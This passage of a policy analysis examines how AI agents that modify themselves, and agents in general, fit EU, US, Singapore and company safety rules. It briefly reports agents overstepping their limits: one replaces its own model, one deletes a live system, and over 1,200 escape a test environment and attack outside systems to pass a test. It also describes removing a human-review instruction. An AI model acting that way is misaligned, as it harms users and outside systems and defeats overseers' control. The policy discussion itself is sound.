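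The companies set different thresholds, however. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of growth at that rate (35², or roughly 1,000-fold) would cross its upper threshold if it happened in one year. OpenAI's equivalent is a fivefold speed-up. If AI progressed three times as fast, it might therefore cross Anthropic's upper threshold but not OpenAI's speed test. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI counts generations of models and Anthropic counts effective compute.

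AI companies decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a safety threshold. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes how Anthropic tested a model that had shown some alarming behaviour, concluded that it posed no major new risk, and still added security measures. The article argues that governments and civil society should set such thresholds instead.

### Where to draw the line on self-improvement

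In Beijing in 2024, a group of leading AI scientists proposed the simpler rule that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule is clear, but it would cover far more than they probably intended. If an agent saves a note that a shop stores its prices in pennies, and makes fewer mistakes as a result, it has improved itself without anyone's approval.

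The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, is working on a narrower line, for recursive self-improvement (RSI). It set up its programme with an $875,000 grant because there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, according to *IST launches RSI Initiative*. The programme's aims, listed in *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, include thresholds that people can act on, and procedures for monitoring systems that can modify their own behaviour and for raising the alarm. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

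The word "configuration" is useful here because a threshold based only on the model would leave out the tools and permissions that let the agent in Irregular's experiment replace its own model.

One way to sort configurations is by how much of the work people still do. @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* describes three steps. In the first, AI writes code and suggests improvements while people set the goals and apply the changes. In the second, AI runs whole cycles of experiments by itself. In one Anthropic project, for example, nine copies of Claude proposed and tested ideas in alignment research for five days, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. In the third, AI also decides which results to keep and what to work on next, so each improved system goes on to develop its successor. A regulator could check most of this by looking in a company's records for who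 approved each change.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes regulation that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it lets a much stronger model help build the next one. His plan would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

A waiting period limits how often gains can compound, even if nobody knows how large each gain will be. If a company could use each new model to build the next in 60 days, it could complete about six rounds in a year. A 60-day wait after each model would cut that to three, and a 90-day wait would cut it to between two and three. The wait would also give outside testers time to look for problems before the company used the new model to build the next one.

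The real effect would probably be smaller, because the company's staff and its previous model could keep doing research during the wait. It would also depend heavily on how the rule defined "much stronger". If a 10-point gain on some index triggered the wait, a company could release two models with gains of 6 points each without triggering it. To prevent this, the rule would need to compare each model with the last one that had been through a waiting period. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the whole plan and called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

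### What happens to the coding agent

The web shop's agent gained a tool, edited its prompt and retrained its model. The table shows which rules would respond to each change.

| Rule | New release tool | Edited prompt | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of an AI system | Covered before and after | Covered before and after | Covered before and after |
| EU "substantial modification" | No new assessment, because the agent isn't high-risk | The same | The same |
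| EU rule on modified general-purpose models | No | No | Only above a third of the original compute |
| FDA change plans | No, because it isn't a medical device | No | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No, the model is far too small |
| Company thresholds for AI research | No | No | No, unless it greatly speeds up AI research |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Yes, as a new risk to assess and limit | Probably, through technical controls | Probably, through technical controls |

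So the agent could go through all three changes without triggering a new duty under any of the binding rules in the table. AAIF's guide advises developers to review an agent's classification whenever they change its purpose, data access, tools or affected users. The new tool would therefore call for a review, but the list doesn't mention edits to the prompt or the model.

Some of these omissions are reasonable. A slightly better repair agent for web shops doesn't threaten the public, and a law that required an assessment for every edited prompt would create more paperwork than regulators could handle. Neither the tool nor the prompt edit looks serious by itself, but the combination is more worrying because the agent can now release code that it hasn't fully tested.

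The result would be different if the same agent did a high-risk job, such as ranking job applicants, and deleted an instruction to send uncertain cases to a person. Once the high-risk rules applied, that edit could be a substantial modification, because the provider hadn't planned it and it weakened human oversight. Deleting those few words would then have more legal effect than retraining the web shop agent's whole model.

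### The case for rules about agents

Supporters of agent-specific rules argue that agents create problems, such as delegated authority, that general AI rules handle badly. If a chatbot quotes the wrong price, a person can still notice before ordering, but an agent with a company's payment details may already have bought the goods. Dziennik.pl's *Agent AI sam kupuje, rezerwuje i wysyła wiadomości. Kto odpowie za błąd?* points out that the company decides what its agent can access. An internal instruction forbidding an operation may not protect the company from a customer's claim if the agent was technically able to carry it out. A rule for agents could require companies to enforce such limits in software.

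Agents can also do damage before anyone stops them. The AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, but Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that this requirement assumes the system can return to a safe state. An agent that makes ten changes a minute will have made 600 if someone checks on it after an hour, and stopping it won't cancel the orders it has placed or restore the files it has deleted. They cite an incident in December 2025 when Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. They argue that effective control depends at least as much on automatic logging and detection of unusual behaviour as on an attentive human.

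Groups of agents can be even harder to supervise. *When AI Runs Itself* describes an incident in which more than 1,200 agents escaped from a developer's test environment and attacked outside systems to pass a test. The developer didn't notice until one of the targets, another AI company, began tracing the attack. The article suggests that companies name a person responsible for each system, as financial firms already do for automated trading, and supervise systems more closely as they become more autonomous.

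Liability is the remaining problem. If the coding agent breaks a shop's checkout, the model's developer, the company that built the scaffold or the shop that approved the release tool could be at fault. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* notes that traditional liability rules depend on clearly defined roles, which agents blur. Gardhouse and Oueslati find a similar gap in the AI Act. Providers of models with systemic risk must address misuse, but providers of agents have only general cybersecurity duties, even though they choose the agents' tools.

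General law already covers part of this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company that owned the broken web shop would still have to rely on its contract.

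### The case against a separate category

The main objection to a rule for agents is that it needs a definition of an agent, and every definition leaves gaps. Nannini and colleagues say the AI Act deliberately omits one so that lawmakers don't have to rewrite the law each time engineers change their designs.

A rule that covers only agents can leave customers unprotected from a fixed program that poses similar risks. Suppose one shop uses an agent that decides case by case whether to refund a customer, and another uses a language model inside a script that always performs the same four steps and then pays. Many definitions would exclude the script because it can't choose its next step. Yet it can pay out just as much money just as quickly, and hidden instructions in a customer's email might trigger a wrong payment just as easily.

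Companies could also redesign or relabel a product to escape the rule. If the law followed the OECD in reserving "agentic AI" for several agents working together, a company could merge five agents into one agent with a longer prompt. If the law exempted systems that ask for approval, a company could hire someone to approve every request without reviewing it. A person who approves 500 commands an hour would meet the wording of the law, but has only about seven seconds for each command, too little time to read the code. Conversely, a company that wants to impress investors may call an ordinary chatbot agentic and become subject to duties that do not improve safety.

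These objections are strong against using "agent" to decide which systems the law covers, but much weaker against advice on how agents can meet existing duties. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask for this kind of advice, not a new legal category. They want the technical standards for the AI Act to explain what human oversight means for a system that acts in many steps, and the AI Office to tell model providers how far they must anticipate the agents that others will build. A company that relabelled its product to avoid such advice would gain little, because the underlying duty would still apply.

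Another option is to write rules about particular powers. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's first task is to list everything its agent can do to the outside world, which data and systems it touches, and whom it affects. Dziennik.pl recommends separating reversible actions from irreversible ones. An agent could fill a shopping basket or draft a message by itself, but if the risk was significant, it would need confirmation before transferring money, signing a contract or deleting data. The same requirement could apply to the refund script, and to the web shop's agent once it received its release tool.
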